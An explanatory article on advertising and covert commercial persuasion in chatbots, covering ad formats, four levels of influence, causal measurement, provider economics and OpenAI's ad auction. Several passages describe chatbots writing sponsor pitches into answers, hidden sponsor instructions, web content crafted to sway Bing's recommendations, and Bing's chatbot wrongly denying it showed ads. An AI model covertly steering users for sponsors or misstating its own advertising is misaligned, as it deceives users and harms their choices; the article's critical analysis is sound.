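# Advertising and Covert Persuasion in Chatbot Answers

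## What counts as advertising inside a chatbot's answer

Chatbot advertising is paid promotion shown to people while they talk with an AI system such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot. The provider, the company that runs the chatbot, can sell two kinds of ad. A separate ad is labelled, has its own wording, and appears beside, below or around the answer. An in-answer ad is written into the answer itself, with or without a label. So far the largest services sell separate ads. In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) reviewed the main services' public documentation as of May 2026 and found no service that disclosed inserting paid content into the generated text.

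Feizi, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) gave an early example of an in-answer ad in *Online Advertisements with LLMs*. They asked ChatGPT how a computer's processor and memory work together and got a one-sentence explanation. Then they asked it to promote "laptop L of brand B" in that response. ChatGPT repeated the explanation word for word and added a sentence on how well the laptop suited exactly the interaction it had just described. If the same sales message had appeared in a box under the explanation, the reader would have seen two texts from two parties instead of a single text in one voice.

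### How a chatbot produces an answer

A large language model, the program at the core of a chatbot, writes by predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on a very large body of text until it can estimate how likely each possible next word or word fragment is in any passage. To answer a question, the software computes these probabilities, picks a word or fragment, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Further training, partly on people's judgements of which replies are better, makes the model more likely to produce answers that users find helpful. The software usually picks with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers, and it makes more sense to ask how often a chatbot recommends a product than whether it does.

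Everything in the model's input affects those probabilities, and the user types only part of it. Before the conversation starts, the provider or a business that has built its own assistant on the model adds a system prompt, which sets the assistant's tone and rules and is normally hidden from the user. Those rules could include a sponsor instruction, which is an instruction to favour a paying company's product. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a conflict of interest. If a sponsored product costs more than its rival but is otherwise equal, no single recommendation serves both the user and the sponsor.

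The input may also contain documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system fetches documents and the model writes its answer from them. A chatbot that looks up this year's running shoes turns the request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, finds the stored pages whose numbers are closest, perhaps reorders them, and adds the top few to the model's input. Qiu and Mei point out that payment could add to a page's relevance score during ranking, and that the answer would still read like ordinary advice.

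On a conventional search results page, the search engine ranks the links and the advertiser supplies the ad. In a chatbot, the same model can answer the question, select which products to highlight and choose how to frame them, as Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) observe in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*.

### From Bing's chat to ChatGPT

Microsoft opened a chat version of its search engine Bing on 7 February 2023. Microsoft's *A new solution to monetize AI-powered chat experiences* (2023) later described it as the first major consumer product to combine free, ad-funded access with an advanced language model in chat. Bing Chat had carried ads since its launch, according to Search Engine Land's *Microsoft explores sharing Bing Chat ad revenue with publishers*, which corrected the many outlets that dated the ads to late March, when Microsoft wrote that it was "exploring"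 them. At first, Microsoft moved its existing search ads into the chat window, and Yusuf Mehdi, the executive in charge, admitted that the company did not yet know what the ideal ad would look like, according to Fortune's *The new Bing is out* (2023).

Some ads in Bing's chatbot were plainly separate from the answer. Synthedia's *New Bing Gets Ads, Hits 100M Chats for the GPT-4-Powered Search* describes an answer about a running shoe's reviews with a row of shoes for sale beneath it, labeled "Sponsored", none of which was the shoe in the question. Other ads appeared inside the answer, with a small "Ad" mark in the same form as a citation. Gizmodo's *Bing Chat Is Already Polluted With Bad Ads* describes one such mark in a list of cybersecurity brands, next to ordinary sources. The reporter could not work out which of the brands, if any, had paid. Another answer containing an ad named the wrong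 car as Honda's cheapest 2023 model, and a reader could not tell whether the mistake came from an advertiser or from the chatbot. When Gizmodo asked the chatbot about its ad formats, it answered that it did not show ads in the chat, which is a good reason not to treat a chatbot's account of its own advertising as evidence.

Google followed in 2024 with AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of some search results. Heinzl (2024) reported in *Google begins wide rollout of ads in AI overview search results* that on 3 October Google began a wide rollout of ads to mobile users in the United States, with sponsored panels above, below and within the summaries. In a demonstration, a question about grass stains on jeans returned cleaning instructions followed by ads for two laundry products. Ads within a summary are panels under Google's "Sponsored" label, not sales pitches that the model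 writes into its instructions.

OpenAI introduced ads later, and amid more suspicion. In December 2025, press reports suggested that its models might prioritize sponsored content in ChatGPT's answers, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. On 16 January 2026, the company announced a test of ads and published its principles for the test in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Under one of them, answer independence, OpenAI commits that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. US Senator Markey remained concerned and wrote to the company that ads in such conversations could deceive users and play on their emotional connection with the chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the test began on 9 February for logged-in adults in the United States on the free tier and the cheapest paid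 tier, and by August ads had also launched in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

### Four levels of commercial influence

A label or box can mark a promotion that appears in a specific place on the screen, but much of what a chatbot could do for a sponsor has no specific place. Qiu and Mei therefore sort commercial influence into four levels by what it acts on: the product the answer names, the way the answer frames the subject, the user's next action, and the user's preferences over time. Suppose a beginner writes, "I want to start running three times a week. What shoes should I get?", and an imaginary company, Brand A, wants the answer to help it.

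The simplest way to advertise in an answer is to name the product. The chatbot may recommend Brand A's shoe in its answer, or a labelled card for the shoe may appear underneath. Qiu and Mei place both at this level. Anyone can find the mention by searching the text for the brand, but the runner cannot see which shoe would have appeared there without the payment, so even an obvious mention is hard to discount.

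Framing can promote a product without naming a brand. The answer might dwell on sore knees, present thick cushioning as the first thing a beginner should look for, and leave out lighter shoes that would have suited this runner just as well. If Brand A dominates the market for cushioned shoes, it gains from every such answer. The paper's examples include advice to buy "a good treadmill", paid for by the leading treadmill maker, and a reply to someone who feels tired that brings up vitamin deficiencies rather than sleep or habits, paid for by supplement companies. Every sentence in such an answer can be true, and no phrase can be marked as sponsored. The only way to find the influence is to compare the answer with the counterfactual baseline, which is what the model would have written to the same request with no commercial interest at work.

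A balanced answer can still steer what the runner does next. It could end with an offer to "find your fit" that leads to a questionnaire on Brand A's website. The AI search company Perplexity once sold a similar product, sponsored follow-up questions, but has reportedly phased it out. The effect grows when the chatbot acts as an agent, carrying out tasks such as searching shops and placing orders. If it searches only one shop, the runner never sees what the others stock. Qiu and Mei consider this more drastic than a search engine demoting a rival, because users can still find the demoted rival by scrolling down.

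Preferences change more slowly. Over a year of chats about training plans, the assistant might keep using Brand A as its example of a proper shoe and treating cushioning as what serious runners care about. It might also store "likes Brand A" in its memory of the user. Eventually the runner asks for Brand A unprompted and thinks of the preference as their own. No single conversation would reveal the influence, so an auditor would have to follow users for months and separate the chatbot's effect from that of every other ad they had seen.

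There is less evidence about shaping preferences than about promoting named products. Qiu and Mei say that much of what is known about framing, redirection and preference shaping comes from demonstrations that they are possible, and that direct evidence of commercial preference shaping in a working product is limited. They therefore draw on related research, such as experiments in which conversations with a model shifted people's political opinions. Advertising can also be hard to separate from advice. "Check reviews before buying" is sound advice, but it is also a promotion if one review site has paid for it. A single answer may also combine several kinds of promotion by naming a shoe, framing the category in its favour and suggesting where to buy it, and only the name is easy to detect.

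### Influence as a difference between two probabilities

To say how much influence there was, Qiu and Mei borrow the notation of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. They define the influence of a commercial intervention as

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the promoted product, u is the user's preferences, and c is the context, such as the question and the conversation so far. The symbol π is the intervention, for example a sponsor instruction, and ∅ means no intervention. The word "do" means that someone sets the condition, as in an experiment, instead of observing who happened to meet it. This matters because ads for running shoes go to people who are already asking about running shoes, and who would buy more running shoes than other people even if the ads had no effect.

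Suppose a thousand beginners ask the question. Without a sponsor, the chatbot recommends Brand A's shoe to 200 of them, a probability of 0.20. With a sponsor instruction, it recommends the shoe to 500, a probability of 0.50. The influence is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30, or 30 percentage points. An advertiser who claimed credit for all 500 recommendations would be counting about 200 that Brand A would have received without the instruction.

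The same arithmetic also captures framing. Suppose each answer favours either cushioned or lightweight shoes, and the model recommends Brand A's shoe in 40% of the answers that favour cushioning and in none of the others. If half of all answers favour cushioning, the shoe's overall probability of being recommended is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Now a sponsor pays for framing alone, and the share of answers that favour cushioning rises to 90%. The probability becomes 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the influence is 0.16, even though the model still recommends Brand A's shoe in 40% of the answers that favour cushioning. The calculation also works for redirection, with the possible next steps in place of the two kinds of shoe, and for preference shaping, with the user's possible later tastes in their place.

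The paper defines P as the probability that the product is "recommended or selected", but a chatbot recommending a product and a buyer choosing it are separate events. OpenAI's promise of answer independence concerns only the first. It amounts to a claim that ads do not change the probability that the answer recommends a product. The separate ad below the answer may still change what people buy, which is presumably why advertisers pay for it.

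The baseline is also harder to establish than the formula suggests. Answers vary from run to run and with small changes in wording, so a tester needs many answers both with and without sponsorship. An unsponsored model also has leanings of its own. If its training text heavily praised a famous brand, it may recommend that brand too often, and the formula would count this as no influence. Qiu and Mei concede that commercial framing and a model's existing leanings are hard to tell apart, since both work through emphasis and omission. A large difference doesn't prove harm either. A runner overwhelmed by two hundred shoe models may be glad to be shown a good one. But in the case Wu and colleagues describe, the sponsored product costs more and offers nothing extra, so the user is worse off.

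### Who is behind the influence

Brand A's shoe could rise from 0.20 to 0.50 without a paid ad. Qiu and Mei separate paid advertising, in which an outside company pays the provider, from self-preferencing, in which the provider favours its own products without being paid. A provider with its own sportswear shop might do the latter. Outsiders can also manipulate the model without the provider's cooperation, for instance by writing web pages or product descriptions designed to influence its answers. In an experiment by Nestaas and colleagues, cited by Qiu and Mei, manipulated web content made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a target camera.

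The runner sees much the same answer in all of these cases, but the remedies differ. Paid advertising calls for disclosure, self-preferencing for competition law, and outside manipulation for better security. A provider that refuses to sell ads therefore solves only part of the problem. Anthropic has promised that its chatbot Claude will stay free of ads and that advertisers will not influence its responses, but a shoe company can still tune its website to be picked up by chatbots. It is also not always clear where honest effort ends and manipulation begins. According to research that Qiu and Mei cite, adding citations and statistics to a page can raise its visibility in generated answers by up to about 40%, and a page with good citations may well deserve to be seen.

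### Subliminal and covert influence

Warnings about advertising in chatbots often use the word "subliminal", which has a narrow meaning in psychology. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) explains it with two thresholds. A stimulus passes the objective threshold when it is strong enough to affect behaviour, and the subjective threshold when the person is aware of having perceived it. A subliminal stimulus passes the first threshold but not the second. The standard example from the debate over the European Union's AI Act is a hypothetical inaudible sound, played in a lorry's cab, that keeps the driver on the road for longer than is safe.

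A written answer hardly fits this description, because the reader can see every word of it. Influence is covert when the user does not recognise its commercial purpose, even if the words are in plain view. Most warnings about "subliminal" chatbots are about covert influence in this sense. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, for example, write of "below-the-radar advertising", but their subject is product promotion in ordinary sentences. Replication Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* (2026), a blog post about AI agents that negotiate, goes further and argues that talk of subliminal effects distracts from a more likely danger. An AI system can flatter a person, create urgency, learn which arguments appeal to them and stress some facts over others, all in the open, and the evidence that hidden stimuli sway consumers is weak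 by comparison.

Bermúdez and colleagues prefer a broad definition of "subliminal". They count a technique as subliminal if people are likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how it works, or of its effect on their decisions. They wrote this as guidance for designers working under a draft of the AI Act, and the term's legal meaning is a separate question. They had a serious reason to broaden the definition, since none of the AI techniques that worried them most involved an imperceptible stimulus, and the narrow definition would have excluded them all. But the broad definition covers a great deal, including a make-up advert whose slogan changes with the viewer's predicted personality, even when the viewer knows it is an advert. Such an advert is not covert influence in the sense above, because its commercial purpose is plain and only its method is hidden.

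A clear label can turn covert influence into open persuasion by revealing its commercial purpose, but it cannot make an inaudible sound audible. The label also has to show what it applies to. Bing's "Ad" marks in 2023 showed that an answer contained advertising, but not which part of the answer was advertising.

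## Why providers turn to advertising, and why some refuse

Showing results to one more person costs a search engine very little, but a chatbot has to compute each answer afresh. OpenAI had more than 100 million paying users in autumn 2026, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws partly on Bloomberg. By October, more than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. So roughly one user in twelve pays, and every question from the rest costs the company money.

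The cost of serving free users is harder to estimate. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the cost of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 at more than $9 billion. That is about $11 per person for the roughly 800 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. But OpenAI also needed computing power to train new models and to serve subscribers and business customers, so a typical free user presumably cost much less.

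### What the ads earn

Most of the published figures are annualized, which means the company scales up its income from a short period to twelve months. Annualized income from ChatGPT's ads reached $100 million within six weeks of their launch in February 2026, PPC Land reported. It reached $1 billion by 31 August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, later said it was $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

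Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reported that OpenAI's total annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations. The calculations below use that total and OpenAI's own user counts.

| Time in 2026 | Annualized ad revenue | Weekly users | Ad revenue per weekly user, per year | Share of OpenAI's revenue |
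|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August | $1 billion | 1 billion | $1.00 | 2% |
| Before the holidays | $2 billion | 1.2 billion | $1.67 | 4% |
| After Cyber Monday | $3 billion | 1.2 billion | $2.50 | 6% |

These numbers are rough. The weekly users include subscribers on ad-free plans and people in countries without ads, so average revenue per person who sees ads is higher. The $3 billion rate also follows one of the busiest shopping days of the year, so the $2 billion rate may better reflect an ordinary month.

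Advertisers pay to reach people who are about to make a decision. An OpenAI executive said in August that 20% of weekly users show commercial intent, meaning they are considering a purchase, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is bringing ChatGPT ads to 31 European countries*. If all the ad revenue came from that fifth, each would bring in $12.50 a year at the post-Cyber Monday rate. The number of advertisers grew from tens of thousands in August to more than 100,000 by 21 October, though the October figure counts every business that has ever run a campaign.

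Ad revenue does not come close to covering OpenAI's losses. The company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of pay in shares (金融界, 2026, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*). Including that pay gives the $13.5 billion loss that some other outlets reported. Ads at $3 billion a year bring in $750 million a quarter, about 7% of the adjusted loss, even if selling them costs nothing.

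A comparison with Google helps explain why OpenAI has turned to advertising. To close a gap of $10.9 billion a quarter with ads alone, OpenAI would need almost $44 billion more a year, or about $36 per weekly user. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $225 billion of revenue for 2025 in a category that is mostly search advertising. It does not report how many people use its search engine, but if four billion do, that is about $56 per user. Advertising as a whole makes up roughly three-quarters of Alphabet's revenue. OpenAI could therefore change its finances without matching Google, but it would have to earn many times what it now earns per user, and Google has been building its ad business since 2000.

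### Commissions on purchases

A provider can also take a cut of what people buy through the chatbot. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* lists ecommerce in OpenAI's revenue plans, along with advertising, subscriptions and paid access for software developers. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people in the United States buy from Etsy sellers without leaving the chat. Merchants paid a fee on each completed purchase. By March 2026 OpenAI had pulled back, letting merchants use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products.

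Commissions create a conflict of interest even in a chatbot that carries no ads. If one shop sells a running shoe for $100 and pays the provider a 2% commission, and another sells the same shoe for $97 and pays nothing, sending a runner to the first shop earns the provider $2 and costs the runner $3. That sale would bring in most of what ChatGPT's ads earn from an average weekly user in a year. The provider also earns no commission if the runner keeps the old shoes, whereas advertisers who pay for views or clicks pay whether or not the runner buys.

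When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, it said that products available through the feature would get no preference in the results. But it also said that when ranking merchants that sold the same product, it would consider whether each offered Instant Checkout, along with price, quality and availability. Shoppers may well find it convenient to pay inside the chat, which is a legitimate reason to count this. OpenAI's commercial interest also favours the same merchants, however, and shoppers cannot tell from the ranking alone which reason decided the order.

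### The case for wider access

OpenAI publicly argues that ads fund access for people who cannot or will not pay for it themselves. The company wrote in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) that ads help to "democratize access to the best AI" by supporting its free and low-cost plans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called the idea "unsettling" and a "last resort", according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since a last resort can still widen access. Altman paused all work on ads in December 2025 during an internal "code red", according to PPC Land, and the ads launched about two months later.

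In *Monetizing Intelligence*, Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) worked out when the argument about access holds. They model a single provider that offers a menu of plans, each with its own answer quality, amount of advertising and price. Quality can mean a better model, more computation per answer or a larger allowance of messages, and each improvement costs more than the last. Ads make the service less useful, either because a sponsor's product displaces a better one or because people hold back information they don't want used for advertising. Better answers make the ads more valuable.

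Users differ in how much they value quality. Ji and colleagues write this as a number θ between 0 and 1, which each user knows and the provider does not. The provider knows only how the values spread across the population, with F(θ) as the share of users at or below θ and f(θ) as the density of users around it. What matters to the provider is the "virtual value" of serving a user:

v(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ)

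The first term is what the user would pay for a little more quality. The second is what the provider loses elsewhere, because improving a cheap plan leads some subscribers to switch from the expensive ones unless the provider lowers their prices. If the values of θ are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the formula reduces to 2θ − 1. A user with θ = 0.3 then has a virtual value of −0.4. This user would pay for the service, but each unit of quality they receive would reduce the provider's total subscription income by 0.4. A provider that sells only subscriptions therefore gives nothing useful to anyone below θ = 0.5. If ads earn more per unit than 0.4 plus the computing cost, serving the user at θ = 0.3 becomes profitable.

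So far this supports OpenAI, but the same model predicts that other users lose, including some who never see an ad. Suppose a premium subscriber gets $30 a month of value from the top plan and would get $12 from a middle plan that costs $5. The middle plan would leave them $7 better off, so the provider can charge at most $23 for the top plan before they switch. If ads make the middle plan worth only $9 to them at the same price, switching would leave them just $4 better off, and the provider can charge $26 for the top plan, $3 more for the same service. Ji and colleagues find that in the part of the menu that has both plans with some ads and plans with none, users of both kinds lose compared with a subscription-only menu, while some users on fully ad-supported plans gain.

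Ji and colleagues identify settings in which a moderate cap on advertising gives consumers a larger total benefit than either a complete ban or no limit. The cap makes the lower plans more useful, which pushes the provider to price the top plan more competitively, but leaves some ad revenue to pay for quality. They also find that cheaper computing can reduce the amount of advertising per user while raising total ad revenue, because better answers make each remaining ad worth more.

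Several of the model's assumptions matter for ChatGPT. In the model, users can give up the service but cannot switch to a competing chatbot. Ji and colleagues also assume that better answers make ads more valuable, though they acknowledge that existing studies do not measure this link directly. They assume, too, that users know how much the ads degrade each plan when they choose one, which is reasonable for a labelled panel but much less so for a sales pitch that users do not recognise.

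The comparison with a subscription-only menu is the most doubtful part of OpenAI's own claim. ChatGPT was free and carried no ads for more than three years, while investors covered the losses. Compared with that period, ads gave existing free users nothing new at first, and some of them lost something. Whether ads widened access depends on how long investors would have kept covering the losses, and on whether OpenAI would otherwise have cut the free plan or slowed its improvement. Forlini reports a projected cash outflow of $45 billion in 2026, which makes cuts plausible. But a source told Forlini that OpenAI also had about $130 billion on its balance sheet, so a sudden end to free access does not look like the only alternative to ads.

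### The case for staying free of ads

An ad can also drive a user away. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models this risk. Each time a user without a subscription asks a question, the provider chooses whether to include an ad in the answer. The user then either uses the answer or goes elsewhere. An ad earns money immediately if the user stays to read it, while an ad-free answer improves the user's experience of the service and makes them more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. In the model, repeated ads make users more likely to leave for good, although they can also lead some to subscribe sooner.

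Both answers cost the same to compute, so that cost drops out of the comparison. The provider should show the ad when

P × R > β × (V₁ − V₀)

P is the chance that the user engages with the answer, and R is what the ad earns if the user does. V₁ is the user's expected future value to the provider after an ad-free answer, and V₀ is that value after an answer with an ad. β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the provider gives to later income.

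Suppose an ad earns 6 cents, the price of a single view when ChatGPT's ads launched at $60 per thousand, and 90% of users engage. The ad is worth 5.4 cents. Suppose also that a user who returns is worth $20 in future income, and that 99.9% return after an ad-free answer but only 99.5% after an answer with an ad. The ad costs the provider 0.4% of $20, or 8 cents, in lost future income. If β is close to 1, the provider should leave the ad out. For a user worth only $10, the loss falls to 4 cents and the provider should show it. A tiny change in the return rate can determine whether the provider should show an ad, and few outsiders can measure that change.

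Zhang and colleagues find that competition pushes providers towards ad-free answers, because users annoyed by ads can switch to a competitor. In their simulated markets, providers that showed many ads earned more at first but ended up with fewer users and slower growth in subscriptions. Switching to ad-free answers later did not fully reverse these losses. The results depend on how strongly people react to ads, which is an assumption of the model. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from over 1 billion in August to over 1.2 billion in October, while OpenAI was adding ads in dozens of countries. This is weak evidence that labelled ads have not driven people away in large numbers, though growth might have been faster without them.

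The model treats an ad as either present or absent, and it does not cover how to design plans of different quality, which Ji and colleagues study. In the model's ad-free case, the provider gives away good answers to attract future subscribers. This works for people who might one day subscribe but does little for those who never will, and OpenAI's argument about access is mostly about the second group.

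Anthropic's policy for Claude is close to the ad-free case. In February 2026, the company argued that people tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search box, often about personal matters, and that advertising would create a reason to look for a sale in those conversations. In its example, an assistant with no interest in a sale can explore stress, habits or the bedroom environment with a user who has trouble sleeping, while an ad-funded one has an incentive to steer the conversation towards a product. Anthropic also objected to ads kept separate from the answers, because a company that earns from them gains when people spend longer in the chat, and the most useful conversation may be a short one. It left open the possibility of changing its policy and promised to explain its reasons if it did.

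Refusing ads also costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, which has far more free users to pay for. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, and its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, according to 金融界, although the two companies count sales through cloud partners differently. Anthropic has also used its refusal to promote itself, with Super Bowl commercials that mocked OpenAI's decision to run ads. This doesn't make its reasons insincere, but its policy has not yet faced the kind of financial pressure that OpenAI is under.

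Perplexity has argued both for and against advertising. When it began testing sponsored follow-up questions in November 2024, it said subscriptions alone would not bring in enough to share revenue with publishers. In April 2025 its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, spoke of using data from its web browser to sell highly personalised ads. By February 2026 Perplexity was retreating from advertising, and its executives told the *Financial Times* that ads could make people doubt the answers. The follow-up questions carried labels, and Perplexity said advertisers had no say in the replies. If its executives were right, labelling ads does not fully prevent that doubt.

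### Whether reputation can keep answers honest

OpenAI calls users' trust its "North Star", and it has a financial reason to protect that trust. Well over nine-tenths of its revenue comes from subscriptions, business contracts and other sales that depend on people finding the answers reliable. Selling answers to sponsors could drive away its most important customers, but that risk may not be enough to make outside checks unnecessary.

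Customers can only punish a provider for ads they notice. In Zhang and colleagues' model, an ad costs the provider money because people react to it, and a label lets them recognize it. But if the sponsor's shoe appears in an ordinary sentence of advice, the runner has no particular reason to leave, and experiments suggest that buyers rarely notice such steering. In the example above, 99.9% of users would then return with or without the ad, so the 8-cent loss would disappear and the ad would be profitable at any price above zero. A rival with honest answers could not win these users over either, because they would not know anything was wrong with the answers they had.

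Reputation also restrains a provider less when it needs money soon. If a provider counts future income at only half its value, the 8-cent loss counts as 4 cents, and the 5.4-cent ad looks worth showing. OpenAI was struggling in December 2026 to complete a $20 billion funding round, according to Forlini. In its August announcement, OpenAI said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT. In advertising, "native" usually describes an ad that takes the form of the content around it. OpenAI did not specify a format, and it repeated in the same announcement that its ads are always labelled and separate from the answers.

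Users could discover a hidden promotion, an employee could leak a sponsor instruction, or an advertiser could show a journalist the sales pitch. OpenAI's public promise of answer independence would make such a discovery more damaging, because the company would have broken a specific commitment. How much this deters a provider depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose hidden steering would earn $1 billion a year and the chance of exposure were 5% a year. Exposure would have to cost the company $20 billion, or 40% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, before the risk outweighed the gain. If the chance were 50%, a loss of $2 billion would be enough.

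## How separate ads are chosen and shown

OpenAI says the software that picks ads in ChatGPT has no part in writing answers, which makes its promise of answer independence easier to keep. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the company described this design in October 2026. The advertising services, their models and their code are separate from the system that generates replies, so an advertising fault does not delay an answer.

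### From conversation to screen

If the beginner who wants running shoes adds in a second message that one knee aches after long walks, the ad system turns the conversation into short search queries, perhaps "cushioned shoes for new runners", and into embeddings, the same kind of lists of numbers that help a chatbot find web pages. It then searches an index for ads with similar numbers. The search is approximate, which makes it fast because it doesn't compare the conversation with every ad, but it sometimes misses a good match.

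A language model with extra training for selecting ads interprets the chat and nominates candidate ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) calls this model an orchestrator. It works out what the user is looking for over several turns and runs the auctions, but it does not decide who wins them. A separate auction tool determines the placement and the price.

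The system also checks the candidates for eligibility, relevance and likely engagement. Further filters apply targeting and policy rules, spread each campaign's budget over time and remove duplicates. At the last check, the system can still withhold an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late to display. An ad that passes appears below the reply with the advertiser's name, logo, headline, description and image. Another model, not the one that answered the question, writes a neutral introduction for each placement. So even a separate ad can include machine-written text, and readers have to trust OpenAI that it is neutral.

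Advertisers have less control in ChatGPT than on a search engine, where they can bid on keywords. In ChatGPT they write a "context hint" of up to 280 characters, according to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), a guide for marketers. A shoe company might write "people who are taking up running and worry about injuries". OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, says the hint guides the matching but does not guarantee that the ad will appear in any particular conversation. The system also considers the ad's text and the page it links to. Advertisers cannot see the queries that OpenAI's system writes from conversations, and OpenAI has no plans to give them reports on individual prompts, as Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*.

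### A worked auction

OpenAI describes its auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". The highest bid does not necessarily win, and the winner pays the least that would still have won. Suppose shoe company A bids $4 per click and its ad has a 2% chance of a click, while company B bids $3 and has a 3% chance. Multiplying the two numbers gives the value of showing each ad once:

A: $4 × 0.02 = $0.08

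B: $3 × 0.03 = $0.09

B wins despite its lower bid. It pays about $2.67 per click ($0.08 ÷ 0.03), the bid that would have matched A's 8 cents. The bids are realistic, since OpenAI recommends starting at $3 to $5 per click, but the click rates are invented.

This pricing rule gives B no reason to bid less than a click is worth. If a click is worth $3 to B, it could bid $2.70 and still win, but it would still pay $2.67. If it bid $2.60, it would lose the auction and miss out on a profit of 33 cents per click.

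That reasoning holds when there is only one ad position to sell. OpenAI has also tested placements with several advertisers (von Hoffman, *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*), and in those a lower bid can earn an advertiser more. Suppose the top position gets three clicks per hundred showings and the second gets two, and each advertiser pays the next-highest bid for each click. A company that values a click at $3 faces rivals bidding $2.50 and 50 cents. In the top position it would make 50 cents on each of three clicks, or $1.50. In the second it would make $2.50 on each of two clicks, or $5, so it should bid between 50 cents and $2.50 to get the second position.

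OpenAI has not published its exact formula. It says the system is meant to maximize value for both advertisers and users, which suggests that the weight reflects more than the chance of a click. If OpenAI also multiplied by a relevance score, say 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, the same bids as before would now make A the winner, by 0.072 to 0.045, and A would pay $2.50 per click. A user who sees only the winning ad cannot tell how much relevance and money each contributed to its selection.

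### Who sees ads, and near which topics

ChatGPT shows ads to logged-in adults on its Free and Go plans, and the program had reached 89 countries by late October 2026. More expensive plans and business accounts have no ads, and OpenAI excludes accounts it believes belong to under-18s. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, people on the free plan can opt out of ads if they accept fewer messages a day.

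OpenAI has loosened its rules on ad topics since the launch. In February, it said that ads could not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health or politics. In April, it stopped blocking medical, legal and financial advice by default, which it called a "more precise approach" in its log of policy updates, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. From July, health and finance companies could apply for approval case by case, while legal services stayed barred, according to TechWyse's *OpenAI Opens ChatGPT Ads to Some Health and Finance Advertisers*.

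OpenAI's remaining restrictions on ads depend more on the user's situation than on the subject. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, distinguish "brand-unsafe contexts", which could embarrass an advertiser, from "sensitive user contexts", which concern what people confide to ChatGPT. TechWyse explains that an approved health company may advertise, but not beside a conversation about the user's own medical condition. Ads can presumably appear beside a question about electric toothbrushes but not beside one about a lump in the breast. The runner's aching knee could be treated either way.

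In *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, the marketing software company SE Ranking tested more than 50,000 commercial prompts, the kind people type when they are thinking of buying something. Ads appeared for 28.69% of the healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, compared with 2.64% in Google's AI Mode, a chat version of its search engine. The ChatGPT figure means that OpenAI's launch announcement is no longer a reliable guide to where ads appear. Because the prompts were commercial, however, the figure can't be applied to all health questions, such as those about symptoms.

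### What OpenAI uses, and what advertisers receive

OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the current chat, even if the user has switched ad personalization off. If personalization is on, OpenAI may also use "select signals" from past chats and memories, along with the ads that the user has clicked or hidden. Personalization was on by default at the February launch, and rough location and language settings also affected which ads appeared, according to Intelligibberish's *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy* (2026). Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls* reports that users can switch personalization off, see why they got a particular ad, and delete their ad history and inferred interests without deleting their chats.

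Europeans started with a more limited version of the ads. According to OpenAI's help page for users, personalized ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes this more limited kind. Someone who asks about mattresses may see a mattress ad based on the question, their rough location and their device, and OpenAI asks them before personalizing the ads further.

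Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views, clicks and purchases, but not users' conversations, memories or personal details. Much of the data goes from advertisers to OpenAI. An advertiser can add the "OpenAI Pixel", a piece of code, to its website or connect its sales records, so that OpenAI learns which clicks led to purchases. IPA's *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar* also mentions "custom audiences", which in online advertising usually means customer lists uploaded by the advertiser.

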